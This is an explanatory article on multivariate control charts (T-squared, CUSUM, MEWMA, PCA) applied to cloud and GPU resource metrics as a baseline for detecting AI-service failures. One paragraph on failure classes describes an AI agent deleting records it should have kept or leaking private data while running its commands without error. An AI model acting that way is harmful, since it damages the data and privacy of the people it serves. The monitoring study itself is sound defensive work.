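# Multivariate control charts on cloud resource metrics as a baseline for detecting AI-system failures

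## Control charts, cloud telemetry and the kinds of AI failure

Statistical process control (SPC) monitors a running process by comparing its measurements with limits learned from normal operation. Its main tool is the control chart, which plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when the statistic crosses a limit. Manufacturers have used control charts since the 1920s to catch worn tools and bad batches. A multivariate control chart combines several measurements into one statistic, so a single limit covers them all.

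Cloud deployments of AI systems produce many measurements, such as processor load, GPU power, memory use, response times and traffic. An operator can easily feed these into a multivariate chart without inspecting the model or reading anyone's conversations. It is less clear how much the operator can learn about the AI system itself from such a chart, since a server can run normally while the model on it gives worse answers.

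### What a control chart does

A commuter records how long each trip to work takes and finds an average of 30 minutes, with a standard deviation of 3. Traffic lights and weather add or remove a few minutes, which is ordinary variation, also called common-cause variation. One morning a bridge closes and the trip takes 52 minutes. This is special variation, because it has a particular cause that the commuter could identify. A control chart of the trips would have a centre line at 30 minutes and limits at 21 and 39, three standard deviations ("three sigma") to either side.

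If the variation follows a normal distribution, a point falls outside three-sigma limits by chance with probability 0.0027, according to NIST's *What are Control Charts?*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook. Such a point is a false alarm. According to the handbook, the figure is arbitrary, and the right one depends on how many needless searches for a cause management will tolerate. For the commuter, it means one false alarm in about 370 trips, or roughly a year and a half of working days. The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of samples before an alarm, and it should be long while nothing is wrong and short after a fault. If new traffic lights add 3 minutes to every trip, the chance that a trip crosses a limit rises to about 2.3%, so the commuter waits 44 trips on average for the alarm. Tighter limits would shorten the wait but bring more false alarms.

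Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos (2006), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts*, divide the work into two phases. In Phase I the analyst checks whether past data came from a process that was in control, meaning it showed only its ordinary variation, and sets the limits. In Phase II the analyst compares new data with those limits. Phase I involves much more than drawing a chart, because the analyst has to understand the process well enough to know which past data to trust. If the commuter leaves the week of a rail strike in the record, the standard deviation comes out too large, the limits are too wide, and the chart misses later delays.

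A control chart can also mislead when it raises no alarm. NIST gives the example of 30 points that all lie within the limits, with the first 25 above the centre line and the last five below it. No point triggers an alarm, yet something has plainly changed. Also, "in control" means only that the process is steady, so a chatbot that has always got a third of its answers wrong counts as in control.

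For the multivariate case, suppose the commuter also records the departure time. A 36-minute trip is ordinary, and so is leaving at six in the morning, but a 36-minute trip at six, when the roads are empty, is odd. Separate charts of trip length and departure time would both miss it. Bersimis and colleagues warn that monitoring related measurements independently "can be very misleading" for this reason. Servers have many similar pairs of measurements. For example, high GPU power is normal under heavy traffic but suspicious when almost no requests are coming in.

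### From telephone equipment to data centres

According to SAS's *Uses of Shewhart Charts*, Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, introduced the control chart in 1924 and elaborated on it in a 1931 book. Bell's engineers had a practical interest in it because the company buried amplifiers and other equipment underground, where repairs were expensive. Shewhart's chart covered one measurement at a time. Harold Hotelling, a statistician, extended the idea to several correlated measurements in a 1947 paper on testing bombsights. His statistic, T-squared, is a single number for how far a set of measurements lies from its normal mean, given the normal correlations.

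A single number does not show which measurement moved. Bersimis and colleagues quote four conditions that the statistician J. Edward Jackson set for any multivariate procedure. It should determine whether the process is in control, have a stated overall risk of false alarm, account for the relationships among the variables, and help identify the problem if the process is out of control. T-squared meets the first three when its assumptions hold, but identifying the problem takes extra work.

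In 1954 E. S. Page, at Cambridge, published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It accumulates small deviations, so that a lasting small shift eventually crosses the limit. The commuter's three extra minutes are unremarkable on any single trip, but they add up over the weeks. Page also defined the average run length in that paper. Statisticians later developed multivariate versions of CUSUM and a related chart, MEWMA, which plots a weighted average of recent observations, giving the newest the most weight.

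The best-known application of control charts to computing dates from 1995, when J. P. Buzen and A. W. Shum presented Multivariate Adaptive Statistical Filtering (MASF) at the conference of the Computer Measurement Group, an association of computer performance specialists. In *“Perfomalies”. Change and Anomaly Detection in Performance data* (2023), the group still called the paper very influential. *Software Performance Analytics in the Cloud*, a tutorial by the Alibaba engineers Chow and Zhu, lists MASF among the methods that many data centres have deployed.

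MASF addresses a problem that Shewhart's factories mostly did not have, which is that the normal load on a computer varies with the time of day and the day of the week. As Wang, Viswanathan and colleagues describe the method in *Statistical Techniques for Online Anomaly Detection in Data Centers*, the analyst sorts past measurements by hour and weekday, which gives up to 168 slots, and computes a mean and standard deviation for each. The analyst then compares new data from a Monday at nine with limits based on earlier Mondays at nine, typically set at three standard deviations. Despite the "multivariate" in its name, the method they describe does not use correlations between metrics, so it looks closer to a large collection of Shewhart charts than to Hotelling's T-squared.

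Hotelling's T-squared and related methods reached computing by other routes. Ye and Chen, working on intrusions into information systems, found T-squared hard to scale to large amounts of data and used a simpler distance measure instead. Network researchers adopted a related technique, principal component analysis, to detect anomalies. It reduces many correlated variables to a few combinations of them, and a dispute followed over its limitations. Camacho, Pérez-Villegas and colleagues later pointed out that neither the proponents nor the critics had been fully aware of the methodology that industrial statisticians had been developing for this purpose for more than three decades.

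### The telemetry of an AI service

Telemetry is all the measurements a running system emits. For an AI service it comes in layers, and the lowest is the host, the physical or virtual machine with its processor, memory and network connection. Kardani Moghaddam, Buyya and Kotagiri (2018), in *Performance-Aware Management of Cloud Resources*, list processor and memory utilization, incoming requests, thread counts and response time among the metrics that cloud monitors collect. Operators choose how often to sample, anywhere from every second to every hour. Short intervals catch fast changes but take more storage and processing, while long ones delay detection. The interval also determines how much time a run length represents. An in-control ARL of 370 samples means a false alarm about every fifteen days with hourly sampling, and about every six minutes with one sample a second.

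The next level above the host is the accelerator, usually a GPU, which does most of a large model's arithmetic. NVIDIA's *DCGM Exporter Metrics* documents what the company's management software reports for each one: clock frequencies, temperatures, power draw, energy, utilization, traffic and retries on the link to the host, and driver error codes, known as XIDs. Some of these metrics cannot be charted directly. Datadog, a monitoring company, describes the energy metric as total consumption since boot, which can only rise, so the analyst has to convert it to a rate first. The XID metric holds the code of the last error, and averaging these codes is meaningless because a higher code does not mean a worse error.

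The serving engine is the software that accepts requests, groups them into batches and runs the model on them. vLLM is one open-source engine, and its *Metrics* gives a good idea of what can be measured at this layer. Queue length is the number of requests waiting to be processed. Time to first token is the time between a request's arrival and the first token, or fragment of text, in the answer. Inter-token latency is the time between one token and the next. The engine also caches intermediate results so that when a prompt begins like an earlier one, it can reuse the computation for the shared part. The cache hit rate is the share of looked-up tokens that the engine finds in the cache. When this rate drops, the same traffic requires more computation.

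vLLM distinguishes metrics of the server as a whole from metrics of individual requests, and treats the server's as explanations of the requests'. A long wait for the first token, for example, makes sense beside a long queue and a full cache. With an empty queue it would be puzzling, and this is the sort of broken relationship that a multivariate chart exists to catch.

The metrics so far are resource metrics, which measure what the system consumes or how fast it serves requests. The next layer measures the model's outputs, including how long the answers are, how often the model refuses, whether the text has the right format, and how it compares with last month's. The two layers overlap slightly, because the engine counts output tokens and records why each answer ended. But the engine can't judge the answer, and it counts a request as successful if it finished. In the sample readout in vLLM's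 documentation, 131 of the 132 requests counted as successful ended because they hit the length limit.

The top layer is measured accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Machines don't record it automatically as they run, so someone has to collect questions with known answers, or have people or another model grade a sample of the outputs. The resulting data tends to be sparse and late. Operators therefore have the most data about the layers furthest from accuracy, which is what their users care about.

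### Four kinds of failure

"The AI system is failing" covers very different events, and four classes are enough to keep them apart.

A resource fault exhausts, overloads or breaks something the service runs on. Memory leaks, failed GPUs and floods of requests are examples. Kardani Moghaddam and colleagues name fluctuating workloads, malfunctioning hardware and buggy software as causes, and define performance degradation as abnormal behaviour that makes the performance indicators worse. A wrong answer delivered at the usual speed does not count as degradation under that definition. The definition suits cloud resource management, but it means that this literature provides evidence about resource faults and little about the quality of answers.

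A fail-slow fault slows a system without stopping it or producing an error. A GPU that lowers its clock speed to stay within its power or temperature limit is a likely example. Netdata's *Nvidia Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM)* includes an alert for a GPU that has throttled because of power limits within the past five minutes. Some throttling is normal under heavy load, so deciding whether a given case is a fault requires comparing it with usual behaviour.

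In a silent quality failure, the model's outputs become less correct or useful while the service stays up and returns no errors. An engineer might deploy the wrong version of a model, or a setting that garbles a small share of answers. The failure might also occur without any change to the deployment, if users start asking about things the model handles badly.

The last class is unwanted actions by an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, for instance by running commands, sending messages or editing files. An agent may delete records it should have kept or pass private data to a stranger. Such actions can cause harm even when every command runs without error and the agent carries out the whole task competently. The harm often occurs on a system other than the one that hosts the model.

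These classes group failures by their effects, so one cause can produce failures in several classes. A defective GPU may crash (a resource fault), run slowly (a fail-slow fault), or return wrong numbers at full speed (a silent quality failure).

### Two meanings of "baseline"

In monitoring, a baseline is first of all the record of normal behaviour produced in Phase I. BMC's *Using MASF*, the manual for a commercial implementation, calls this record a reference set. It contains measurements from several days of normal operation, and the software uses them to calculate an expected average and spread for each value. Users can keep separate sets for weekdays, weekends and shifts. The manual warns that MASF is only as valuable as its reference set.

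Building a good record of normal operation can be laborious. Betti, Crisostomi and colleagues (2019), in *Condition monitoring and early diagnostics methodologies for hydropower plants*, had eleven months of signals from two Italian power stations but no labels identifying past faults. They had to reconstruct the normal periods through repeated discussions with the plant operators, and they retrained their model every two months. The models, software and users of AI services also change, so an old record may soon be out of date.

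In research, a baseline is also the simple method that a more complex one must beat. Betti and colleagues used a Hotelling chart this way. Their own indicator, built on a small neural network, outperformed it over more than a year of operation. Wang and colleagues similarly used Gaussian thresholds, which are limits that assume normally distributed data. They injected faults into a test auction website running on five virtual machines. Gaussian thresholds on smoothed data caught 58% of the anomalies, with a false positive rate of 8%. Their best alternative, which compares the whole distribution of recent values with several earlier patterns, caught 86%, with a false positive rate of 4%.

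Such comparisons depend heavily on how well the researchers set up the simple method. When Wang and colleagues applied Gaussian thresholds to the averages of successive windows of data, detection fell from 58% to 6%. A new detector would have a much larger lead over this windowed version than over the original. Betti and colleagues set the limit of their Hotelling chart at three standard deviations above the mean of its past values, rather than deriving it from the probability distribution that Bersimis and colleagues give for the statistic. It is hard to know how much of the new indicator's lead would remain with a different limit.

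Each meaning of "baseline" raises a question about AI services. The first is whether an operator who has a record of normal behaviour and charts only resource metrics can tell that a deployed AI system is failing, and for which of the four classes of failure. The second is how many failures a more elaborate detector would catch that a well-set T-squared or CUSUM chart on the same data would miss.

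## How the multivariate charts are computed

In Phase I, the analyst estimates the mean vector and covariance matrix that all the charts in this section use. The mean vector lists each metric's normal average. The covariance matrix has each metric's variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair of metrics elsewhere. The covariance of two metrics is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The charts differ in how they turn new readings into a single number, and this determines which faults they catch quickly.

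### T-squared

Hotelling's T-squared for a reading x is

T² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the mean vector, Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is one number. Its square root is the Mahalanobis distance of the reading from the mean. With one metric, T² is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean, so a three-sigma limit corresponds to T² = 9. With several uncorrelated metrics it is the sum of those squares. Correlation changes the sum: deviations that normally occur together count for less, and deviations that rarely occur together count for more.

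Suppose that a server's GPU power averages 400 watts with a standard deviation of 50, that its request rate averages 100 per second with a standard deviation of 20, and that the two have a correlation of 0.9. The analyst first standardises each reading by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. For standardised power a, standardised request rate b and correlation ρ, the formula becomes

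T² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

At a busy moment the server draws 500 watts and receives 140 requests per second, which is (2, 2) in standardised form. T² is then (4 − 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or about 4.2. This is below 11.8, the limit for a false-alarm probability of 0.0027, and about one normal reading in eight has a T² at least this high. Later the server draws 500 watts with only 60 requests per second, which is (2, −2). T² is then (4 + 7.2 + 4) / 0.19, or 80, which is far over the limit, although both metrics are within three standard deviations of their means.

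T² depends heavily on the estimated correlation, ρ. For the reading (2, −2), T² equals 8 / (1 − ρ), which is 80 when ρ is 0.9, 160 when ρ is 0.95, and 40 when ρ is 0.8.

*Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts*, part of an online textbook, charts real measurements of two positively correlated characteristics in 20 groups of four. Groups 10 and 20 fall outside the limit on the T-squared chart, but separate charts of the two characteristics raise no alarm.

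Separate charts also produce more false alarms. If an operator puts three-sigma limits on each of 20 independent metrics, about one in every 19 samples will trigger at least one false alarm. Wider limits would reduce the false alarms but make every chart less sensitive. A T-squared chart has a single limit, which the analyst can set to give the same overall false-alarm rate whether the chart covers two metrics or 20.

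The chart has no lower limit, because a small T² only means that the reading is close to the mean. The chart therefore raises no alarm if the monitoring software freezes and keeps sending the same ordinary reading for every metric, because T² stays constant. A single frozen metric is easier to catch. If the power reading sticks at its mean while the request rate keeps varying, T² exceeds 11.8 whenever the request rate is more than 1.5 standard deviations from its own mean, which happens in about 13% of samples.

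### Where the limit comes from

The right limit depends on how the analyst obtained the mean and covariance. If the analyst knows both exactly and the metrics jointly follow a normal distribution, T² for p metrics follows a chi-squared distribution with p degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of p squared independent standard normal variables. The limit is the value that T² exceeds with the chosen false-alarm probability, α, and the in-control ARL is 1/α. With two metrics and α = 0.0027, the limit is 11.8 and the ARL is 370.

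In practice the analyst has only estimates from m past readings. A new reading in Phase II then differs from the estimated mean for two reasons, its own variation and the error in the estimates, so large values of T² are more common than the chi-squared distribution predicts. Bersimis and colleagues give the corrected limit, which uses the F distribution:

limit = [p(m + 1)(m − 1) / (m(m − p))] × F(α; p, m − p)

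With two metrics and α = 0.0027, the limit is 18.5 for 20 past readings, 12.8 for 100 and 11.9 for 1,000. Course slides from USP, the University of São Paulo, allow the simpler chi-squared limit when there are more than 100 past readings. At about 100 readings, using that limit in the two-metric example still raises the false-alarm probability from 0.0027 to about 0.0042, and the increase grows with the number of metrics.

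Phase I needs a third distribution, because the analyst is checking the same readings that produced the estimates. An extreme reading pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the covariance, which caps its own T² at (m − 1)²/m. With 20 readings, no value can exceed 18.05, however extreme the reading. The beta distribution has such a cap, and the Phase I limit is

limit = [(m − 1)² / m] × B(α; p/2, (m − p − 1)/2)

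*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) applies both limits to the same 30 readings of three variables, with α = 0.005. When all 30 are treated as a Phase I set, the limit is 10.8, and the 24th reading exceeds it. When the first 20 serve as the reference and the other ten as new data in Phase II, the limit is 21.7, and the 24th reading again raises the first alarm. The chi-squared limit would have been 12.8 in both cases. The Phase I chart needs all 30 readings, while the Phase II chart could have raised the alarm as soon as the 24th arrived.

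Bad data in Phase I can also hide other bad data. The textbook gives an example with ten groups of ten readings on three variables, in which the T-squared chart at first shows nothing wrong. The tenth group is far more variable than the rest, and removing it cuts the determinant of the covariance matrix, a one-number measure of overall spread, from 17.1 to 9.1. The seventh group then crosses the limit. The analyst may have to remove data and recheck the chart several times, looking for a cause each time before discarding anything.

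The R package that the textbook uses, qcc, sets α by default to 1 − (1 − 0.0027)ᵖ, where p is the number of metrics. Adding metrics therefore raises α, which lowers the control limit and produces more false positives, although the textbook describes the setting as a way to reduce them. With four metrics, the in-control ARL would be about 93 samples, compared with 370 at α = 0.0027.

### CUSUM and small shifts

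T-squared uses only the latest reading, so it responds well to a large, sudden change and poorly to the small, lasting ones that CUSUM accumulates. For a single metric with standardised readings y, a CUSUM chart keeps two sums:

C⁺ᵢ = max(0, C⁺ᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k)

C⁻ᵢ = max(0, C⁻ᵢ₋₁ − yᵢ − k)

A two-sided CUSUM chart keeps two running sums, one that grows when readings run high and one that grows when they run low. It raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit h. At every step the chart subtracts an allowance k, which keeps ordinary variation from accumulating. Analysts usually set k to half the shift they want to detect, measured in standard deviations.

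*Chapter 6 Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, from the same textbook, gives an example with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The mean rises by about 1.3 standard deviations after the seventh reading. The eighth reading is 59.8, or 1.95 standard deviations above the old mean. The upper sum was 0.14 before this reading, so it becomes 0.14 + 1.95 − 0.5, or 1.59. Over the next four readings it rises to 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, passing the limit of 5 at the twelfth reading. None of the 15 readings reaches a three-sigma limit.

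The chapter also gives run lengths for a three-sigma chart, a CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5, and an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart. Each new EWMA value is a weighted average of the latest reading and the previous EWMA value. The chapter gives the latest reading a weight of 0.4.

| Shift in the mean (standard deviations) | Three-sigma chart | CUSUM | EWMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no fault) | 370 | 465 | 370 |
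| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 58 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.95 |

The CUSUM detects a one-sigma shift in about 10 samples, compared with about 44 for the three-sigma chart, and it also gives fewer false alarms. The commuter whose trips became three minutes longer would have found out in two working weeks instead of nine. The three-sigma chart is slightly faster than the CUSUM for a three-sigma shift, so analysts often run the two together, according to the textbook. The EWMA chart is a good compromise because it has the same fault-free ARL as the three-sigma chart and is at least as fast for every shift in the table.

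Giving the CUSUM a head start, by beginning its sums at h/2 instead of zero, cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 samples to 6.35, while the fault-free ARL falls only from 465 to 430. This would suit a server that has just restarted after a repair that may not have worked.

Combining the methods further has little benefit. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) tested a chart that feeds an EWMA into a CUSUM. In simulations, it detected very small shifts slightly faster than a plain CUSUM, but medium and large shifts substantially more slowly.

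### Crosier's multivariate CUSUM

R. B. Crosier extended CUSUM to several metrics in 1988. His chart accumulates a vector U, with one entry for each metric. At each step the analyst adds the new deviation from the mean, giving V = U + x − μ, and computes the Mahalanobis length of the result:

Y = √(Vᵀ Σ⁻¹ V)

If Y is no larger than k, U returns to zero. Otherwise the new U is V × (1 − k/Y), which shortens V by k without changing its direction. The chart raises an alarm when the length of U exceeds h.

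In the earlier example of power and request rate, suppose the chart uses k = 0.5 and h = 5.5, which according to Bourazas gives a fault-free ARL of about 200 for two metrics. Three readings in a row are (0.6, −0.6), so power is slightly high and the request rate slightly low. Each reading has a T² of 7.2, well under the limit of 11.8. Each deviation has a length of 2.68, and because all three point the same way, each raises the chart by 2.68 − k, or about 2.2. The chart goes from 2.2 to 4.4 to 6.5, which exceeds h and triggers an alarm at the third reading.

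Crosier also proposed a simpler scheme, which *Prospective Detection of Outbreaks* (2017) describes in the context of disease surveillance. The scheme reduces each reading to its distance from the mean, T, and runs an ordinary one-sided CUSUM on those distances, so it loses the direction of each deviation. When a reading of (−0.6, 0.6) follows one of (0.6, −0.6), the two largely cancel in the vector version, as random variation should, but the simpler scheme adds both distances. Bersimis and colleagues report that the vector version has better run lengths.

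An operator who knows how a fault will shift the metrics can instead use Healy's version of the CUSUM. For example, a memory leak should raise memory use without raising traffic. Healy's method projects each reading onto the expected direction of the shift and charts the result as a single metric, but it may respond slowly or not at all to a fault in an unexpected direction.

### MEWMA

Lowry and colleagues extended EWMA to several metrics in 1992. Their chart, MEWMA, smooths the whole vector of deviations:

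zᵢ = r(xᵢ − μ) + (1 − r)zᵢ₋₁

The weight r lies between 0 and 1. Averaging makes z less variable than the raw readings, and after a few steps its covariance matrix settles at Σ × r/(2 − r). The chart uses this smaller matrix to compute T² for z and raises an alarm when T² exceeds a limit. With r = 1 there is no smoothing, and MEWMA is the same as the T-squared chart. *Covariate-Adjusted Functional Data Analysis for Structural Health Monitoring* (2024) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range of r for detecting small shifts. Successive values of z share past readings, so the chi-squared limit no longer gives the intended ARL, and analysts generally find the limit by simulation. For r = 0.1 and a fault-free ARL of 200, the limit is 8.66 with two metrics and 37.0 with twenty.

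For T-squared, MEWMA and Crosier's vector CUSUM, the only property of a shift that affects the expected detection delay is its Mahalanobis length. If power and request rate both rise permanently by half a standard deviation, the length is only 0.51, because the two normally rise together. If power rises by half a standard deviation and request rate falls by the same amount, the length is 2.24. The charts therefore detect a small departure from a strong correlation much sooner than an equally small rise in load.

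*Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts* reproduces the run lengths that Lowry and colleagues calculated for T-squared and for MEWMA with r = 0.1. The fault-free average run length is 200 throughout.

| Length of the shift | T-squared, 2 metrics | MEWMA, 2 metrics | T-squared, 20 metrics | MEWMA, 20 metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 116 | 28.1 | 174 | 64.1 |
| 1 | 42.0 | 10.2 | 117 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 34.3 | 8.0 |
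| 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 9.1 | 5.2 |

With two metrics, T-squared is faster only for the largest shift in the table, and with twenty it is slower for every shift. Putting every available metric into a T-squared chart delays its alarms, because metrics that carry no information about a fault add random variation to T-squared and force the limit up. A shift of length 1 takes 42 samples to detect with two metrics and 117 with twenty.

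MEWMA has its own weakness, called inertia. If the average z has drifted by chance to one side of the mean when a fault pushes the metrics to the other, z has to move back before it can cross the limit. Bersimis and colleagues mention running a T-squared type of chart alongside MEWMA as a remedy. They rate MEWMA at least as good as Crosier's vector CUSUM on run lengths, so choosing between those two matters less than using a chart with memory.

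### Charts on principal components

The covariance matrix for p metrics has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries, or 210 for 20 metrics and 5,050 for 100. Chang and Ghafariasl (2025) point out in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* that estimating them all takes a large Phase I data set. Some server metrics also duplicate each other. Used and free memory, for example, add up to a constant, so a covariance matrix that includes both has no inverse and the analyst cannot compute T².

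Principal component analysis is the usual remedy. Its combinations of metrics are uncorrelated and come in order of how much they vary. For standardised power and request rate, the first component is (a + b)/√2, which rises and falls with the overall load. Its variance is 1.9 out of a total of 2, or 95%. The second is (a − b)/√2, with a variance of 0.1, and it measures the mismatch between power and traffic. The analyst keeps the first few components and computes two statistics:

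T² = z₁²/l₁ + … + z_k²/l_k

SPE = z²_(k+1) + … + z²_p

Here z₁ to z_p are a reading's values on the components, and l₁ to l_k are the variances of the k components kept. SPE, the squared prediction error, is the squared distance from the reading to the nearest point that the kept components can reproduce. Because SPE adds squared errors without scaling them, the analyst should standardise the metrics first so that those with large numeric ranges don't dominate.

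Yu and Sun (2012), in *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring*, recommend an approximate limit for SPE that G. E. P. Box devised. The limit is a constant g times a chi-squared value with h degrees of freedom. Here g = θ₂/θ₁ and h = θ₁²/θ₂, where θ₁ is the sum of the discarded variances and θ₂ is the sum of their squares. With one component kept in the example, g is 0.1, h is 1, and the limit for α = 0.0027 is 0.9.

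T² on the kept components detects unusually large movements that follow the normal pattern, while SPE detects broken relationships between metrics. The reading (2, −2) has a first component of zero, so its T² is also zero, but its SPE is 8, about nine times the limit. An overload of (5, 5) has an SPE of zero and a T² of 26, against a limit of 9. An operator who charted only the kept components would miss the server that draws full power with hardly any traffic. Running both charts at α = 0.0027 roughly doubles the false alarms. Yu and Sun compute a combined index by dividing each statistic by its limit and adding the results, then apply a single limit to the sum.

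### False alarms across a fleet

A monitoring system that samples every 15 seconds takes 5,760 samples a day. At a false-alarm probability of 0.0027 per sample, either a three-sigma chart on one metric or a T-squared chart gives about 16 false alarms a day per machine, or about 15,500 a day across 1,000 machines. The CUSUM with an ARL of 465 would still give about 12,400 a day across those machines. Nobody could investigate that many, so limits that suit a factory taking hourly samples must be adjusted for use here.

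Suppose the operator will accept one false alarm a day across all 1,000 machines. Each machine then needs a fault-free ARL of 5.76 million samples. An ordinary chart of one metric needs its limits moved from 3 to about 5.2 standard deviations, and it then takes about 84,000 samples, or two weeks, to detect a one-sigma shift. The CUSUM needs an h of about 14.4, by a standard approximation, and detects the same shift in about 29 samples, or seven minutes. Accumulating evidence therefore helps far more at fleet scale than the textbook run lengths suggest, at least if readings are independent and normally distributed, which server metrics often are not.

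Another option is to average the samples before charting them. Five-minute averages give 288 values a day and, with three-sigma limits, about 780 false alarms across the fleet. The standard deviation of an average of 20 independent samples is about 4.5 times smaller than that of a single sample, so a lasting one-sigma shift becomes a 4.5-sigma shift and usually raises an alarm in the first full window. However, averaging makes brief faults harder to detect. A six-sigma spike in a single sample is obvious on a chart of raw readings, but it moves the five-minute average by only 1.3 of the average's own standard deviations.

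### Tracing an alarm to its metrics

A simple first step after an alarm is to look at a separate chart of each metric, preferably with wider limits to allow for the number of charts. This works when one metric has moved a long way, but not for the reading (2, −2), where both values are within their own charts' limits.

A better method is to leave out one metric at a time and recompute T². The decrease in T² is that metric's contribution, given all the others. Runger, Alt and Montgomery proposed this in 1996, and the textbook recommends looking at the metrics with the largest decreases. For (2, −2), removing power leaves only the request rate and lowers T² from 80 to 4, so power's contribution is 76. Removing the request rate instead also gives 76. The calculation correctly shows that the relationship between the two metrics has broken down, but not which metric is at fault.

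The results can also flag a healthy metric. If power is four standard deviations above its mean and the request rate is exactly average, T² is 84. Removing power lowers it by 84, and removing the request rate lowers it by 68. The second drop is nearly as large because such high power is much more unusual when the request rate is average.

Mason and colleagues' T-squared decomposition generalises this approach by splitting T² into one term for the first metric alone, one for the second given the first, one for the third given the first two, and so on. Bersimis and colleagues call it the most promising of the methods they review. Its main drawback is that the terms depend on the order of the metrics. For (2, −2), one order assigns 4 to power and 76 to the request rate, and the other does the reverse. There are p! possible orders for p metrics, or more than 3.6 million for ten, but Mason and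 colleagues later published a scheme that greatly reduces the computation.

Operators of principal component charts mostly use contribution plots, which show how much each metric adds to the statistic that raised the alarm. These plots are easy to produce and need no records of past faults, but they suffer from smearing, in which a fault in one metric inflates the contributions of others. In the earlier example, the power reading is 4 and the request rate is average. If the chart keeps only the first component, the closest point it can reproduce is (2, 2). This leaves errors of 2 for power and −2 for the request rate, so the plot gives the two metrics equal contributions. Alcala and Qin, in *Reconstruction-based contribution for process monitoring*, analyse how traditional contributions can fail to identify even a single faulty sensor with a large error. Their alternative calculates how far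 the alarm statistic would fall if the analyst corrected one metric at a time. *Analysis of smearing-out in contribution plot based fault isolation* found smearing in all three types of contribution it studied, including this one.

Adding metrics can help here, even though it slows down T-squared. Suppose a third metric, such as tokens generated per second, normally moves with the other two, and all three pairs have the same correlation. If only power goes wrong, it accounts for two thirds of the SPE, and each healthy metric accounts for one sixth. Power stands out because the two healthy metrics still agree with each other. This advantage disappears if a fault moves several metrics at once, as server overload probably would.

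*Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis, 2009) gives an example from a chemical process with three strongly correlated variables. The chart raised an alarm at the 101st reading, and two graphical methods both identified the third variable. The engineers then had to look for a cause in the equipment connected with that variable. An operator who learns that GPU power is too high for the traffic likewise has to look for the cause, because the chart can't show whether it is a runaway process, unusually long prompts or a faulty power sensor.

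## What theory says about detection speed and invisible failures

Another design might detect the same fault sooner than T-squared, CUSUM or MEWMA, but for a given false-alarm rate there is a minimum average delay that no design can beat. This minimum depends on how much the fault changes the measurements. If the fault does not change them at all, no design can detect it.

### When CUSUM is the fastest chart

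Tighter limits make any chart detect faults faster, so a fair comparison has to hold the false-alarm rate fixed. *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971) set up such a comparison. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), Lorden considered every rule with a fault-free ARL of at least γ samples and ranked the rules by their average delay in the worst case, where the fault's start time and the readings before it make that delay longest. He needed such a criterion because no rule is fastest for every start time. For example, a chart with tight limits on Mondays and wide ones on other days would be hard to beat on faults that start on a Monday.

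Lorden proved that the ratio of CUSUM's worst-case delay to the shortest possible worst-case delay approaches 1 as γ grows. Moustakides (1986) proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that CUSUM achieves the shortest possible worst-case delay exactly, for every γ.

The CUSUM in these theorems accumulates log-likelihood ratios. The likelihood ratio of a reading is its probability density under the fault, f₁, divided by its density in normal operation, f₀. Its logarithm is positive for readings that point to the fault and negative for readings that point to normal operation. The chart is

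Wᵢ = max(0, Wᵢ₋₁ + ln[f₁(xᵢ) / f₀(xᵢ)])

For a normally distributed metric whose mean rises by δ standard deviations, the log-likelihood ratio is δ(y − δ/2), where y is the standardised reading. With δ = 1 this is y − 0.5, the amount each reading adds to the upper sum of the ordinary CUSUM chart with k = 0.5. This is why analysts set k to half the shift they want to detect.

The theorems assume that readings are independent, that the change is sudden and lasting, and that the analyst knows both f₀ and f₁. T. L. Lai later extended the theory to dependent readings, using a CUSUM that compares each reading with what the previous ones predict (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021, *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*). f₁ is harder to know, because an operator rarely knows in advance what a fault will do to the metrics. For a shift of length 1 and a fault-free ARL of 200, Healy's CUSUM, set to the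 right direction, would take about 7 samples to detect it, with either two metrics or twenty. MEWMA, which has to cover every direction, takes 10 samples with two metrics and 20 with twenty.

Which chart is optimal also depends on the criterion. According to Xie and colleagues, if an alarm is useful only at the moment the fault begins, the best chart is one that judges the latest reading alone, as Shewhart's does. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes M. Pollak's criterion, which is milder than Lorden's and averages over the readings before the fault instead of assuming the worst case. CUSUM also approaches the shortest possible delay under Pollak's criterion.

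### Evidence per sample

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of f₁ from f₀, written D, is the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading once the fault is present. It measures the average evidence of the fault per sample, in nats. Suppose a queue is non-empty in 10% of samples normally and in 50% after a fault. A non-empty queue is five times as likely under the fault, so it adds ln 5, or 1.61 nats, while an empty queue subtracts 0.59. The two are equally common after the fault, so D is the average of 1.61 and −0.59, or 0.51 nats per sample.

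For a normally distributed metric that shifts by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. For several jointly normal metrics, it is half the squared Mahalanobis length of the shift. In the earlier example of GPU power and request rate, D is 0.13 nats when both rise by half a standard deviation and 2.5 nats when they move that far in opposite directions.

The shortest possible delay is then approximately

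delay ≈ ln γ / D

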